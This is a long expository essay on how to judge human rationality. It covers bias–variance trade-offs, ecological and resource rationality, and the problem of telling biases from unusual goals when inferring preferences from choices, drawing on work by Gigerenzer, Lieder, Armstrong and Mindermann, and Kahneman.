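If 12 of 100 rustles come from snakes, someone who always jumps makes 88 mistakes and someone who never jumps makes only 12. But if a needless jump counts as a loss of 1 and ignoring a snake as a loss of 9, the jumper's total loss is 88 and the other person's is 108. An observer who only counted mistakes would say that the jumper had an exaggerated fear of snakes.

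The calculation justifies jumping at a 12% chance, but not believing that the chance is 60%, since a walker can estimate the chance accurately and still jump. The researcher therefore has to know whether a response is an estimate or a precaution, which is hard to tell when people report only that something seems dangerous. Some psychologists go further and argue that false beliefs can themselves aid survival. If they are right, a belief can meet a goal-based standard even though it is inaccurate.

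### How a biased estimate can be more accurate

The biased kitchen scale described earlier always reads 0.05 kg too high, and the unbiased one can be off by up to 0.1 kg in either direction. If all errors in that range are equally likely, the biased scale is more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.0025 compared with 0.0033 for the unbiased scale.

Statisticians generalise the point by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

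expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Variance measures how much the prediction would change if the forecaster had seen different data. Noise is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no forecaster can remove. Reducing bias often increases variance, which may add more error than the reduction in bias removes.

Suppose a commuter is new to a bus route. Its delays average 8 minutes, with a standard deviation of 6. She doesn't know this, but she knows that routes in her city typically average 5. She could predict tomorrow's delay from the average of the days she has seen, which has no bias. Or she could predict halfway between that average and 5, which will be 1.5 minutes too low on average. The table gives bias² plus variance for each method. It leaves out noise, which would add 36 to every figure.

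| Days observed | Her own average | Halfway to the city's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 12 = 12 | 2.25 + 3 = 5.25 |
| 12 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2.25 + 0.75 = 3 |
| 100 | 0 + 0.36 = 0.36 | 2.25 + 0.09 = 2.34 |

She does better with the biased method when she has fewer than 12 days of experience. If the standard is expected squared error, the *unbiased* prediction falls short of it after three days. The result also depends on the route. If the route's true average delay were 20 minutes, the expected squared error after three days would be 59.25 for the halfway method and 12 for her own average.

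Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton conclude from this trade-off that a mind can be better off with biased, specialised heuristics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that the formula applies only to squared error. If every miss is equally bad, however small, bias and variance combine by multiplication instead of addition. Anyone arguing for biased heuristics therefore also has to specify the loss function.

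### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer and other supporters of ecological rationality deny that any single benchmark applies to every task. They ask in which environments a strategy is more accurate than alternatives that use more information and computation. On this view, whether a strategy is rational depends on the environment in which it is used.

Two simple rules illustrate the approach. Tallying counts the clues in favour of each option and treats them as equally important, while the other rule, mentioned earlier, goes by the most reliable clue. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that on many data sets both predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method, particularly when there were few cases to learn from. Regression estimates a weight for every clue, and with little data those estimates vary a lot. Using the simple rules adds some bias but reduces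 variance.

Ralph Hertwig, Jan Woike and colleagues ran a computer tournament, summarised by Schurz and Hertwig, that tested six strategies for choosing between two gambles. The researchers created 20 environments with different patterns of payoffs and probabilities, and generated 6,000 choices in each. All but one of the strategies had to learn about the gambles by drawing samples from them. A strategy's score is the percentage of choices in which it picked the gamble with the higher expected value, so a coin flip would score about 50%. The table shows four of the strategies.

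| Strategy | 5 draws per gamble | 20 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore how often each payoff occurs ("equiprobable") | 93.1% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Avoid the gamble whose worst payoff is likelier ("least-likely") | 54.2% | 61.5% | 64.3% |
| Calculate expected value from the draws | 94.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Calculate expected value from the true probabilities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The equiprobable rule takes a plain average of the different payoffs. If a gamble has paid €40 once and nothing four times, the rule values it at €20, although the average draw was €8. Despite this seemingly serious error, the rule did less than one percentage point worse after five draws than using the frequencies. After 50 draws it did more than five points worse, because the frequencies had become reliable and the rule still did not use them.

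These figures support a weaker conclusion than the regression results do. No heuristic in the tournament beat the calculation from the draws, so the case for the equiprobable rule is that it is almost as good and uses less information. The winning calculation is also easy, since averaging all the draws from each gamble gives the same answer. The researchers scored every strategy by expected value, a classical standard that is wrong for someone who can't afford a large loss. No people took part, so the tournament doesn't show whether people use such rules where they work.

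### Cognitive success

Schurz observed in 2014 that supporters of ecological rationality had avoided any general statement of what success is, although in practice they counted correct predictions and the cost of making them. He and Hertwig later supplied a definition:

cognitive success = validity × applicability.

Applicability is the share of the intended questions that a method answers. Validity is its average score on the questions it answers. Each answer earns the maximum score minus a loss that grows with the error. Suppose a football pundit predicts four matches out of ten and gets three right. The pundit has a validity of 0.75, an applicability of 0.4 and a success of 0.3. A rival who predicts all ten and gets five right has a success of 0.5.

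By this measure, deductive logic does poorly outside mathematics. It never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but it needs general statements without exceptions to reach new conclusions about the world, and few such statements are true. Most useful generalisations, like "birds can fly", have exceptions.

Schurz and Paul Thorn compared four systems for reasoning with generalisations of this kind. Suppose that 95% of birds can fly and 95% have wings. The systems differ in how much they allow a person to conclude:

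- System O allows only trivial steps, such as "birds that are male or not male can fly".
- System P also allows "birds with wings can fly".
- System Z also allows "male birds can fly", because it treats being male as irrelevant to flying unless there is information to the contrary.
- System QC treats the generalisations as if they had no exceptions, and so also allows "things that cannot fly are not birds".

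The last step is risky. In an aviary that holds only 95 parrots and five penguins, for example, most of the birds can fly, but every animal that cannot fly is also a bird.

The simulation used artificial worlds with four yes-or-no features and randomly generated probabilities. Each system received four generalisations with probabilities of at least 0.7 and had to derive up to 460 others, along with their probabilities. A system scored well if its probabilities were closer to the true values than guesses would have been.

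| System | Applicability | Validity | Cognitive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| P | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.011 |
| Z | 10.5% | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| QC | 22.9% | 0.08 | 0.018 |

System Z did best, with about half the validity of O, the most cautious system, but ten times its applicability. The order was the same under three other scoring rules, which is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on one arbitrary choice. It may depend on the worlds, though, because Thorn and Schurz later found that Z is best only where the features are not too orderly, and they had yet to test the systems on natural environments. Someone for whom a false conclusion would be disastrous, such as a pharmacist checking whether two drugs are safe together, could also reasonably prefer O.

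Schurz and Hertwig propose replacing intuitions about correct reasoning with a standard of cognitive success, but they concede that this standard has premises of its own. Intuition can still influence the details of the scoring rule. Concluding that people should use a method because it succeeds requires assuming that it is generally good to help people achieve their goals, which Schurz and Hertwig call a moral intuition. They also assume that every decision involves a prediction. Choosing a car, for example, involves predicting how satisfied one will be with it. Finally, they claim that accurate prediction is useful for nearly all purposes, an exception being a placebo that works only if the patient believes in it.

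Few people would reject the moral assumption. The claim about nearly all purposes is more open to doubt, because it is supposed to give cooks, pilots and politicians the same standard whatever they want. Suppose one smoke alarm misses a fire and gives five false alarms in a year, while another misses no fires and gives 20 false alarms. If a missed fire is as bad as nine false alarms, the first alarm is better, because its errors are as bad as 14 false alarms rather than 20. If a missed fire is as bad as 50 false alarms, the second is better, by 20 to 55. Two people who both want accurate predictions should therefore buy different alarms if they differ in this way about how bad a missed fire is.

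### Resource rationality

Thinking takes time that a person could use for something else. In resource rationality, the cost of thinking is part of the standard. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best procedure h as the one that maximises

expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of carrying out h,

where h has to be a procedure that the person's brain can execute. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as writing cognitive costs into the person's utility function. People can always meet the standard in principle, because it only ranks procedures available to them. Full consistency, by contrast, is out of everyone's reach.

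Finding the best procedure also takes thought, so the standard might seem to require endless calculations about how much to calculate. Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution and learning have already done most of the searching, and that people mostly rely on the resulting habits. They also relax the definition for people with limited information, who need only use the procedure that is best given what they and their ancestors have learned about the environment. Even then, Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to be perfect.

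Anchoring is the best-developed example. Suppose someone's first guess is 20 minutes off and each round of thinking halves the remaining error. They lose 10 points for each minute of error and 30 for each round.

| Rounds of thinking | Error left | Cost of error | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 25 | 90 | 115 |
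| 4 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 120 | 132.5 |

The best policy is to stop after two rounds, when the estimate is still five minutes too close to the first guess. If errors are twice as bad, the person should go on to a third round. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) models the adjustments as partly random instead of steady. Stopping early still leaves the estimates biased towards the starting value, and this bias is part of the best available trade-off.

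Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust more when errors are expensive and less when time is. They recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. Participants saw when a commuter reached a bus stop and predicted when the commuter's bus would leave. Depending on the condition, they lost 30 points per second or none, and 10 points per unit of error or none. The researchers inferred from the answers that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes, and measured how far towards the true figure they moved:

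| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

The differences are large and in the predicted directions, and a second experiment found the same pattern when the researchers supplied the starting number. The percentages are harder to interpret. Nobody could know exactly when a bus would leave, so even the best possible forecaster would have predicted less extreme delays than those that occurred, just as one should predict that a tall man's son will be closer to average height than his father. A figure of 57.8% therefore doesn't show that people stopped 42.2% short of the best possible prediction.

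The participants did not simply maximise their points either. When they lost points for time but not for errors, the best policy was to click anywhere at once, yet people moved about a fifth of the way. They may have wanted to be right for its own sake. Any theory in which people try harder when mistakes are heavily penalised would also predict the ordering of the four conditions. Lieder and colleagues report that more detailed comparisons favoured their model over its rivals.

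The theory explains why people stop adjusting too soon better than it explains why they start from a particular number. A number already in mind takes no effort to retrieve, and one in an experimenter's question may hint at the answer. But a number from a random device gives no hint, so people who start from it are letting an irrelevant number influence their estimates, even if they then stop adjusting at the best point.

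Supporters of resource rationality leave unclear whether it is a standard at all. Lieder and Griffiths say it is not "designed as a new standard of normativity" for assessing judgements, but a method for building models of the mind. In the same article, they call the idea behind it a realistic normative standard for cognitive strategies. In a summary of his doctoral thesis, Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as using the strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. Resource rationality supports the claim that anchoring may be rational only if it is a standard; if it is just a modelling method, it explains the error but does not justify it.

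### Who picks the environment, the score and the cost?

All three accounts leave choices to the researcher, and a critic can suspect that supporters choose whatever makes people's reasoning look good. The most obvious choice is which environment to judge behaviour in. Someone who answers a laboratory question badly may be using a habit that works in daily life, and Lieder and Griffiths note that researchers have explained several apparent biases this way. But the laboratory and the conditions in which humans evolved are also environments, and a habit may succeed in only one of the three.

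Schurz and Hertwig reply that a method's intended tasks depend on what its users generally want from it. A hammer isn't a worse tool because it can't drill holes, but nobody may leave out hard cases to improve a method's score. This rules out the crudest manipulation, but it doesn't settle which tasks count when users want different things from the same method.

Environments also change, so a heuristic adapted to one may fail in the next. Schurz considers this a dilemma for ecological rationality. He proposes combining local methods with general ones, such as a rule for choosing between methods by their past success. In a competition to forecast 1,514 Australian football matches, copying whichever available forecaster had the best record so far earned a success score of 0.577, compared with 0.554 for the best of the 1,071 human participants.

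Those scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. The best human predicted 39% of the matches, with a validity of 0.640, so the definition of cognitive success gives a score of 0.39 × 0.640, or about 0.25. The published score of 0.554 is consistent with a rule that adds half a point for every match left out, as if the person had flipped a coin. Both rules are defensible, and copying wins under both, but its lead is small with the half points and very large without them.

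Mental effort is the hardest quantity to determine, because nobody can observe it directly. Suppose a careful procedure gives results worth ten points more than a quick one. A modeller can make the quick one optimal by assuming that the careful one takes extra effort equivalent to a loss of at least ten points. Without a separate measurement of effort, researchers can use the theory to fault a procedure only if it both gives worse results and takes more effort than some alternative.

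Recent work is more explicit about which processing limits it assumes, but has not settled which ones to assume. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) represents all limits on a decision-maker as one general constraint on processing and leaves the psychological causes open. This is convenient for simulating behaviour, but leaves psychologists little to check against measurements of memory or speed. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) had already raised the problem themselves, asking which constraints a modeller should assume and when. They hold that people have one cognitive architecture, which researchers can describe at several levels of abstraction, each capturing different constraints.

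The way a theorist represents cognitive cost can even change which answer counts as correct. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) reports that, depending on this choice, the best use of limited resources may be a heuristic or a muted response to new evidence. In the experiment with coloured chips, someone who gives the evidence half its proper weight, by taking the square root of the odds, reaches a confidence of 69% instead of the Bayesian 84%. With a suitable cost of processing evidence, 69% could be exactly right. The 2026 paper avoids this by leaving the Bayesian objective unchanged and examining whether any efficient procedure can achieve it, which keeps the definition of a correct answer separate from the question of feasibility.

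Researchers who use resource-rational analysis, like those who use rational analysis, revise their assumptions when people's behaviour does not fit, so they can be accused of making everyone look rational. Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers should stop revising once the assumptions are realistic, even if a substantial gap remains between the model and people's behaviour. Some studies using the method have found that people fall short of its standard. In experiments where people judge which way most of a set of dots are moving, they can earn more by answering quickly and moving on to the next trial, but participants typically gathered more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required.

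A researcher can also avoid the charge by dropping the assumption that people are well adapted. Schurz and Hertwig point out that natural selection improves on what is already there and can get stuck, so a mind may work far less well than it could have. When people do worse than an available method, Schurz and Hertwig recommend both looking for the mental limits that explain the gap and teaching people the better method. Polonioli's *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?* (2015) likewise defends judging people by whether they achieve their goals, while arguing that they often fail to. The evidence he discusses includes people's inaccurate assessments of themselves and their failures to catch liars.

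A further question is whether mental limits should affect the standard at all. Pothos and Pleskac (2022) note in *Rethinking Rationality* that people want decisions in medicine and the courts to be as good as possible, not merely adequate. A physician at the end of a long shift may reason as well as her remaining time and attention allow and still give the wrong diagnosis. Her patient needs to know that the diagnosis is wrong, and her hospital also needs to know why, because training will not help if the problem is the length of the shift.

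## Telling a bias apart from an unusual goal

If the standard is success at a person's own goals, researchers must find out what those goals are. Doctors know that their patients want to get well, so they can tell that a wrong diagnosis has failed them. Other goals are harder to know, and researchers usually infer them from the person's choices, which are also what they want to judge.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work, as people often do, or she may have cared less about the deadline than about whatever else she did that month. Only the first explanation involves a bias, but we can't tell from her working hours which one is right.

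### A discovery or a mistake

The economist Gary Becker, known for the theory of rational addiction, would have explained the missed deadline by the student's preferences. As Kahneman described the method to Herfeld, Becker assumed that people are rational, and when someone seemed to deviate, he concluded that he had learned something about their utility function. He might have taken the student's late nights to show that she likes working under pressure. A behavioural economist would more likely assume that she wanted to finish on time and treat the missed deadline as evidence of how she plans.

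Kahneman, a critic of Becker's method, compared it to astronomy when people thought the planets circled the earth. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers added a small extra circle to its orbit and felt they had discovered something. The comparison is a little unfair, because economists can test a newly discovered preference. If the student likes working under pressure, we would expect her to sometimes put off work she could easily do early. The comparison is fair only if the theorist invents a new preference for every deviation, since then nothing anyone does could count as a mistake.

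Behavioural economists risk the opposite mistake of treating an unfamiliar goal as a bias. The dinner guest who refused the last apple looked inconsistent only to an observer who didn't know that he thought taking the last one was rude.

### One set of choices, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person with two hidden parts. The reward function R states how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into actions, and it contains all the person's skill and all their biases. Together they produce the policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

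p(R) = π.

The observer sees π and wants to know R. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes the cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and the fruit when the fruit is at the front. At least five explanations fit:

| How she turns wants into choices | What she wants | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always does what is best by her own values | Whatever is at the front | None |
| Always does what is worst by her own values | To avoid whatever is at the front | Both choices |
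| Takes the front item regardless | Fruit | Taking the cake |
| Takes the front item regardless | Cake | Taking the fruit |
| Takes the front item regardless | Nothing in particular | None |

Watching her for another year would not help, because every row predicts the same choices. Asking her helps only if we assume that she knows what she wants and tells us truthfully. Her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acted against her own values might speak against them too.

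The same construction works for anyone. A perfect maximiser who values acting exactly as the person does would have the same policy as that person, and so would a perfect minimiser with the opposite values. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy is compatible with every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the data equally well, does not help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits the behaviour, including the true one, yields the policy when one applies its planner to its reward function, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But an absurd explanation such as "she values whatever she does" is hardly longer than that description.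 Suppose the policy's shortest description is 1,000 bits, and that converting an explanation into the policy, or the policy into the absurd explanation, adds at most 20 bits. The true explanation then needs at least 980 bits and the absurd one at most 1,020, so the true one can be simpler by at most 40 bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the true explanation is much longer. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this conjecture informally, and they have to exclude contrived programming languages, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. But the problem of opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra bits, so we cannot use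 simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

To choose between the explanations, an observer therefore has to assume something about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasoning well. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and we can't learn it from observing people's behaviour. They regard their result as an instance of Hume's point about "is" and "ought". People make such assumptions all the time and often share them, so most of us would dismiss the second row of the table without a thought. We agree less about harder cases, such as Allais's choices.

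Armstrong and Mindermann object to using resource rationality to supply the missing assumption, because this would mean treating people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. Resource rationality predicts which shortcuts a well-adapted mind would use.

### Which assumptions are enough?

Computer scientists have studied this question because they want machines to work out what people want by watching them, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues consider three assumptions:

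- The person plans in the same way in similar situations.
- The person is close to optimal.
- The observer already knows what the person wants in some of the situations.

The first is not enough, because someone who always does the worst thing by their own values also plans the same way every time. Adding the second excludes that person, but in the cafeteria it also favours the top row of the table, in which the customer wants whatever is at the front and makes no mistakes. That is Becker's conclusion, which few people would believe about someone choosing cake.

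Combining the first and third assumptions works better. Suppose we offer the customer two envelopes, marked €5 and €10, and she takes whichever is at the front. We can safely assume that she would rather have €10, so we learn that her planner chooses by position. If she chooses food the same way, she took the cake because of where it was. But we still don't know whether she would rather have had the fruit, because choices made by position aren't evidence of what she wants. We can therefore show that a pattern of choices is biased without knowing which choice is the mistake.

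Shah and colleagues tested their assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. They trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned, then used it to infer what the agents wanted. The inferences were somewhat better than those made by assuming the wrong bias, but the network's planning was so inexact that the method lost more accuracy than it gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that such methods will need to include some existing knowledge of human biases.

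Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from market data. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a person's choices depend on their rewards, their beliefs about what will happen, and how much they discount the future, and many combinations of the three produce the same choices. Economists usually fix one or two of these by assumption. They often assume that people's beliefs are correct, which lets them estimate preferences but rules out mistaken beliefs. Where the goal is obvious, as with a player serving to win a game, they can fix the reward instead and estimate the beliefs.

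Other researchers estimate preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing a repeated game, using Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each combination of preferences and errors. This keeps the uncertainty visible, but it does not remove the need for an assumption. If two combinations predict the same choices, then

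odds after the data = odds before the data,

however much data there is. The researcher's starting probabilities decide between them.

### When the assumption is slightly wrong

The most common assumption is that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, but sometimes make mistakes. In its standard form, the odds of choosing tea over coffee are e^(β × d), where d is how much more the person values tea and β measures how reliably they choose. A person with β = 1 who picks tea 73% of the time values it one unit more than coffee. Under this assumption, the frequency of mistakes indicates how much more someone values one option than another, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Without this assumption, an observer learns much less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we know only that someone's choices improve with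 experience until they are close to the best available, we can in general infer their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied what happens when such a model is slightly wrong. A wrong value of β does no harm. If β is really 2, the tea drinker's preference is half a unit instead of one, but every other preference shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. However, even a tiny error in the discount rate can be disastrous. Suppose a project costs 1,000 units of effort now and brings 1,100 units of satisfaction in a year. If a unit next year is worth 0.90 today, the project is worth −10, and if it is worth 0.91, the project is worth +1. When large costs and benefits nearly cancel like this, a small error can reverse the conclusion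 about what someone wants. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred values can be almost unrelated to the true ones, and that this can also happen if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

These are worst cases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed tiny biases that cause huge errors, but they had to place the bias at exactly the actions the observer sees. They proved that if people's behaviour responds smoothly to what they value, the average error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model of their behaviour. They also recorded ten people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers' estimate of where the pad was improved steadily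 as they replaced the assumption of near-perfect play with a more accurate model of these players. This is encouraging, but the proof assumes that a single set of values fits the data best, which sets Armstrong and Mindermann's problem aside.

Getting the kind of bias right may matter more than getting its size right. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in simulations, treating a short-sighted person's choices as merely noisy led to very poor inferences, while assuming short-sightedness was often much better even when the assumed degree was wrong. Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys peanuts because the cashews have sold out, an observer who thinks cashews were available will conclude that the shopper prefers peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) reports that, in the most extreme cases, such an error leads the observer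 towards the opposite of what the person wants.

### True preferences beneath the errors

Economists who advise governments usually judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's preferences. If people's choices contain mistakes, one response is to work out what they would have chosen without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this approach "preference purification", and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rely on it when they recommend "nudges", which are changes in how options are presented. These nudges are meant to steer people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

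In some cases nobody would object to calling a choice a mistake. A gambler who cares only about the money, and would rather win €10 if a die lands on six than €10 if a coin lands on heads, must think the six is more likely. His belief is wrong, and we can work out how he would bet with a correct one. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed correcting "revealed mistakes" of this kind. Infante and colleagues likewise accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake.

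Their objection concerns cases with no such outside check. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Such a large difference seems hard to justify merely by being given the mug, but the difference alone does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Purification depends on the assumption that an answer exists. Infante and colleagues test this assumption with a cafeteria customer called Joe, who behaves like the customer in the table. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes, Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not settle which is better for him, he can take whatever is at the front, as he is inclined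 to, without breaking any rule of reasoning. Joe might therefore make the same choices even if all his limitations were removed.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification pictures a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that causes all the errors. They find no psychological theory of this agent. Slow, deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and may mainly assist it, so there is no reason to expect it to have its own complete set of preferences, as the inner agent is supposed to.

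The objection is strongest against methods that assume a person's real preferences are consistent and then calculate them from inconsistent answers. In one proposal, a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The physician would use prospect theory to estimate how the answers departed from expected utility, remove those departures, and choose the treatment that best fits the corrected preferences. This makes sense if the patient would have considered the departures mistakes. But a patient who agreed with Allais that such departures can be reasonable would get a treatment chosen by a rule they reject.

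Hausman replied that purified preferences do not require an inner agent. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that he regards them as an account of what matters most to a real person, who can confirm or dispute it. Benjamin and colleagues seek such an account by letting people revise conflicting choices, assuming that the revised choices are closer to what people would want after full deliberation. *The econ within or the econ above* also defends purification without an inner agent, by treating rationality as a relation between a person's attitudes instead of a process of reasoning. These replies remove the need for an inner agent, but they do not establish what a person wants when the person has no answer. Joe, for example, could make his attitudes coherent by settling on either cake or fruit.

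Economists can also avoid purification by discarding choices that people made while distracted or confused and accepting whatever ambiguity remains. If someone would take $5 over a mug but would not sell her mug for $5, economists might not say which is better for her. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* points out that once choices depend on context, a measure of welfare cannot both follow people's choices and be independent of context.

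### Kahneman and the true self

Kahneman took both sides of this dispute at different times. In the 1979 paper on prospect theory, he and Tversky wrote that people normally correct their inconsistent preferences when they notice them. In 1996, he criticised the economist Charles Plott for a similar idea, that experience and incentives lead people to discover the consistent preferences they already have. Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology only to explain errors, which he compared to explaining visual illusions but not accurate vision.

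*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) prints emails from February 2015 in which Sugden asked Kahneman how this criticism fitted with support for Sunstein and Thaler. Kahneman answered that people often feel that some of their choices express their "true self" better than others. He said that most would choose the self that is calm and has time to reflect, and that many people's true selves eat fewer sweets than they do.

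Kahneman's evidence included an informal study in which people said whether they would buy another theatre ticket if they had lost theirs, and whether they would buy one if they had lost the same amount of cash. People who answered the ticket question first often said no, then changed their answer to yes after considering the cash. People who began with the cash question said yes to both. Kahneman inferred that people saw their answer about cash as more truly their own. People also gave conflicting answers about a disease expected to kill 600, depending on whether the question mentioned lives saved or lives lost. But when they learned of this conflict, they were "dumbfounded" and had no preference to fall back on.

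Sugden pointed out that this still attributes hidden preferences to people in the cases where it works. Kahneman agreed, but added that these preferences were not rational in the classic sense, "only less unreasonable than some alternatives". Sugden reads this as a retraction of the 1979 passage. Kahneman does retract the suggestion that everyone has underlying preferences that obey expected utility theory, but he need not be giving up the theory as an ideal, which he had still defended to Herfeld a year earlier.

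Kahneman's approach lets the person decide which of their choices was the mistake. Its weakness is that people's views about their true selves may also depend on context. Someone who counts calories on Monday morning may feel on Saturday night that counting calories doesn't reflect who they really are. How often people give a stable answer is an empirical question, and Kahneman's informal observations are weak evidence. Sugden doubted that people would often give one.

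### Misunderstanding as the test

A more cautious approach is to treat a choice as doubtful only if the person misunderstood the options. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut, such as stopping early when adjusting an estimate, may be the best use of a person's effort even if the resulting choice could be improved.

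People can choose badly because they misunderstand their options, aim at the wrong thing, or fail to pick the best option by their own criteria. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove that a person aimed at the wrong thing. Suppose a man drinks a lot of sugary drinks. Researchers might show that he doesn't know the health risks or has never thought about them, but both are failures of understanding. If he knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact will prove him wrong.

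The test was applied to small lotteries, with prizes of up to $30. In one part of the experiment, 666 people filled in a table of the chances and prizes before each choice. When one option was a certain amount, they chose it 74% of the time, although the risky option was worth more on average in half of the cases. They were less cautious when both options were risky, as people are with €3,000 and €4,000. About 11% of the tables contained errors. People who filled in the table correctly chose the certain amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, and their caution also fell more when both options were risky. If misunderstanding had caused the caution, it should have been less common among those who filled in the table correctly.

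The test is not sensitive enough to rule out mistakes in these choices completely. Bernheim and colleagues checked it on problems without risk, such as a choice between $14 and 0.5 × $30, where everyone should take the larger sum. About a quarter of the wrong answers came from people whose tables were correct. The test probably misses even more mistakes in the lotteries, which are harder to understand.

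Two broader tests gave opposite results. Under the first, choices are suspect if people feel unsure about them. People chose the safer option in only 43% of these choices, compared with 78% of the others, which makes the lack of caution suspect. The second test looks for the same pattern in problems without risk, which have a right answer. People favoured the plainly stated sum there too, which suggests that caution is the error. Bernheim and colleagues found faults in both tests. In the first, people often reported low confidence because a lottery might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally, and neither reason is a sign of a mistake. In the second, the pattern was much weaker among people who realised that there was no risk.

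Testing for misunderstanding requires fewer assumptions about what people want, but researchers still have to decide which facts a person needs to understand. Someone who never thinks about average winnings may not care about them or may not know how to calculate them. If someone fails the test, that is a reason not to infer what they want from their choice, but passing does not show that the choice reflects a goal. Joe, for example, would pass whether he took cake or fruit, because he knows what both are.
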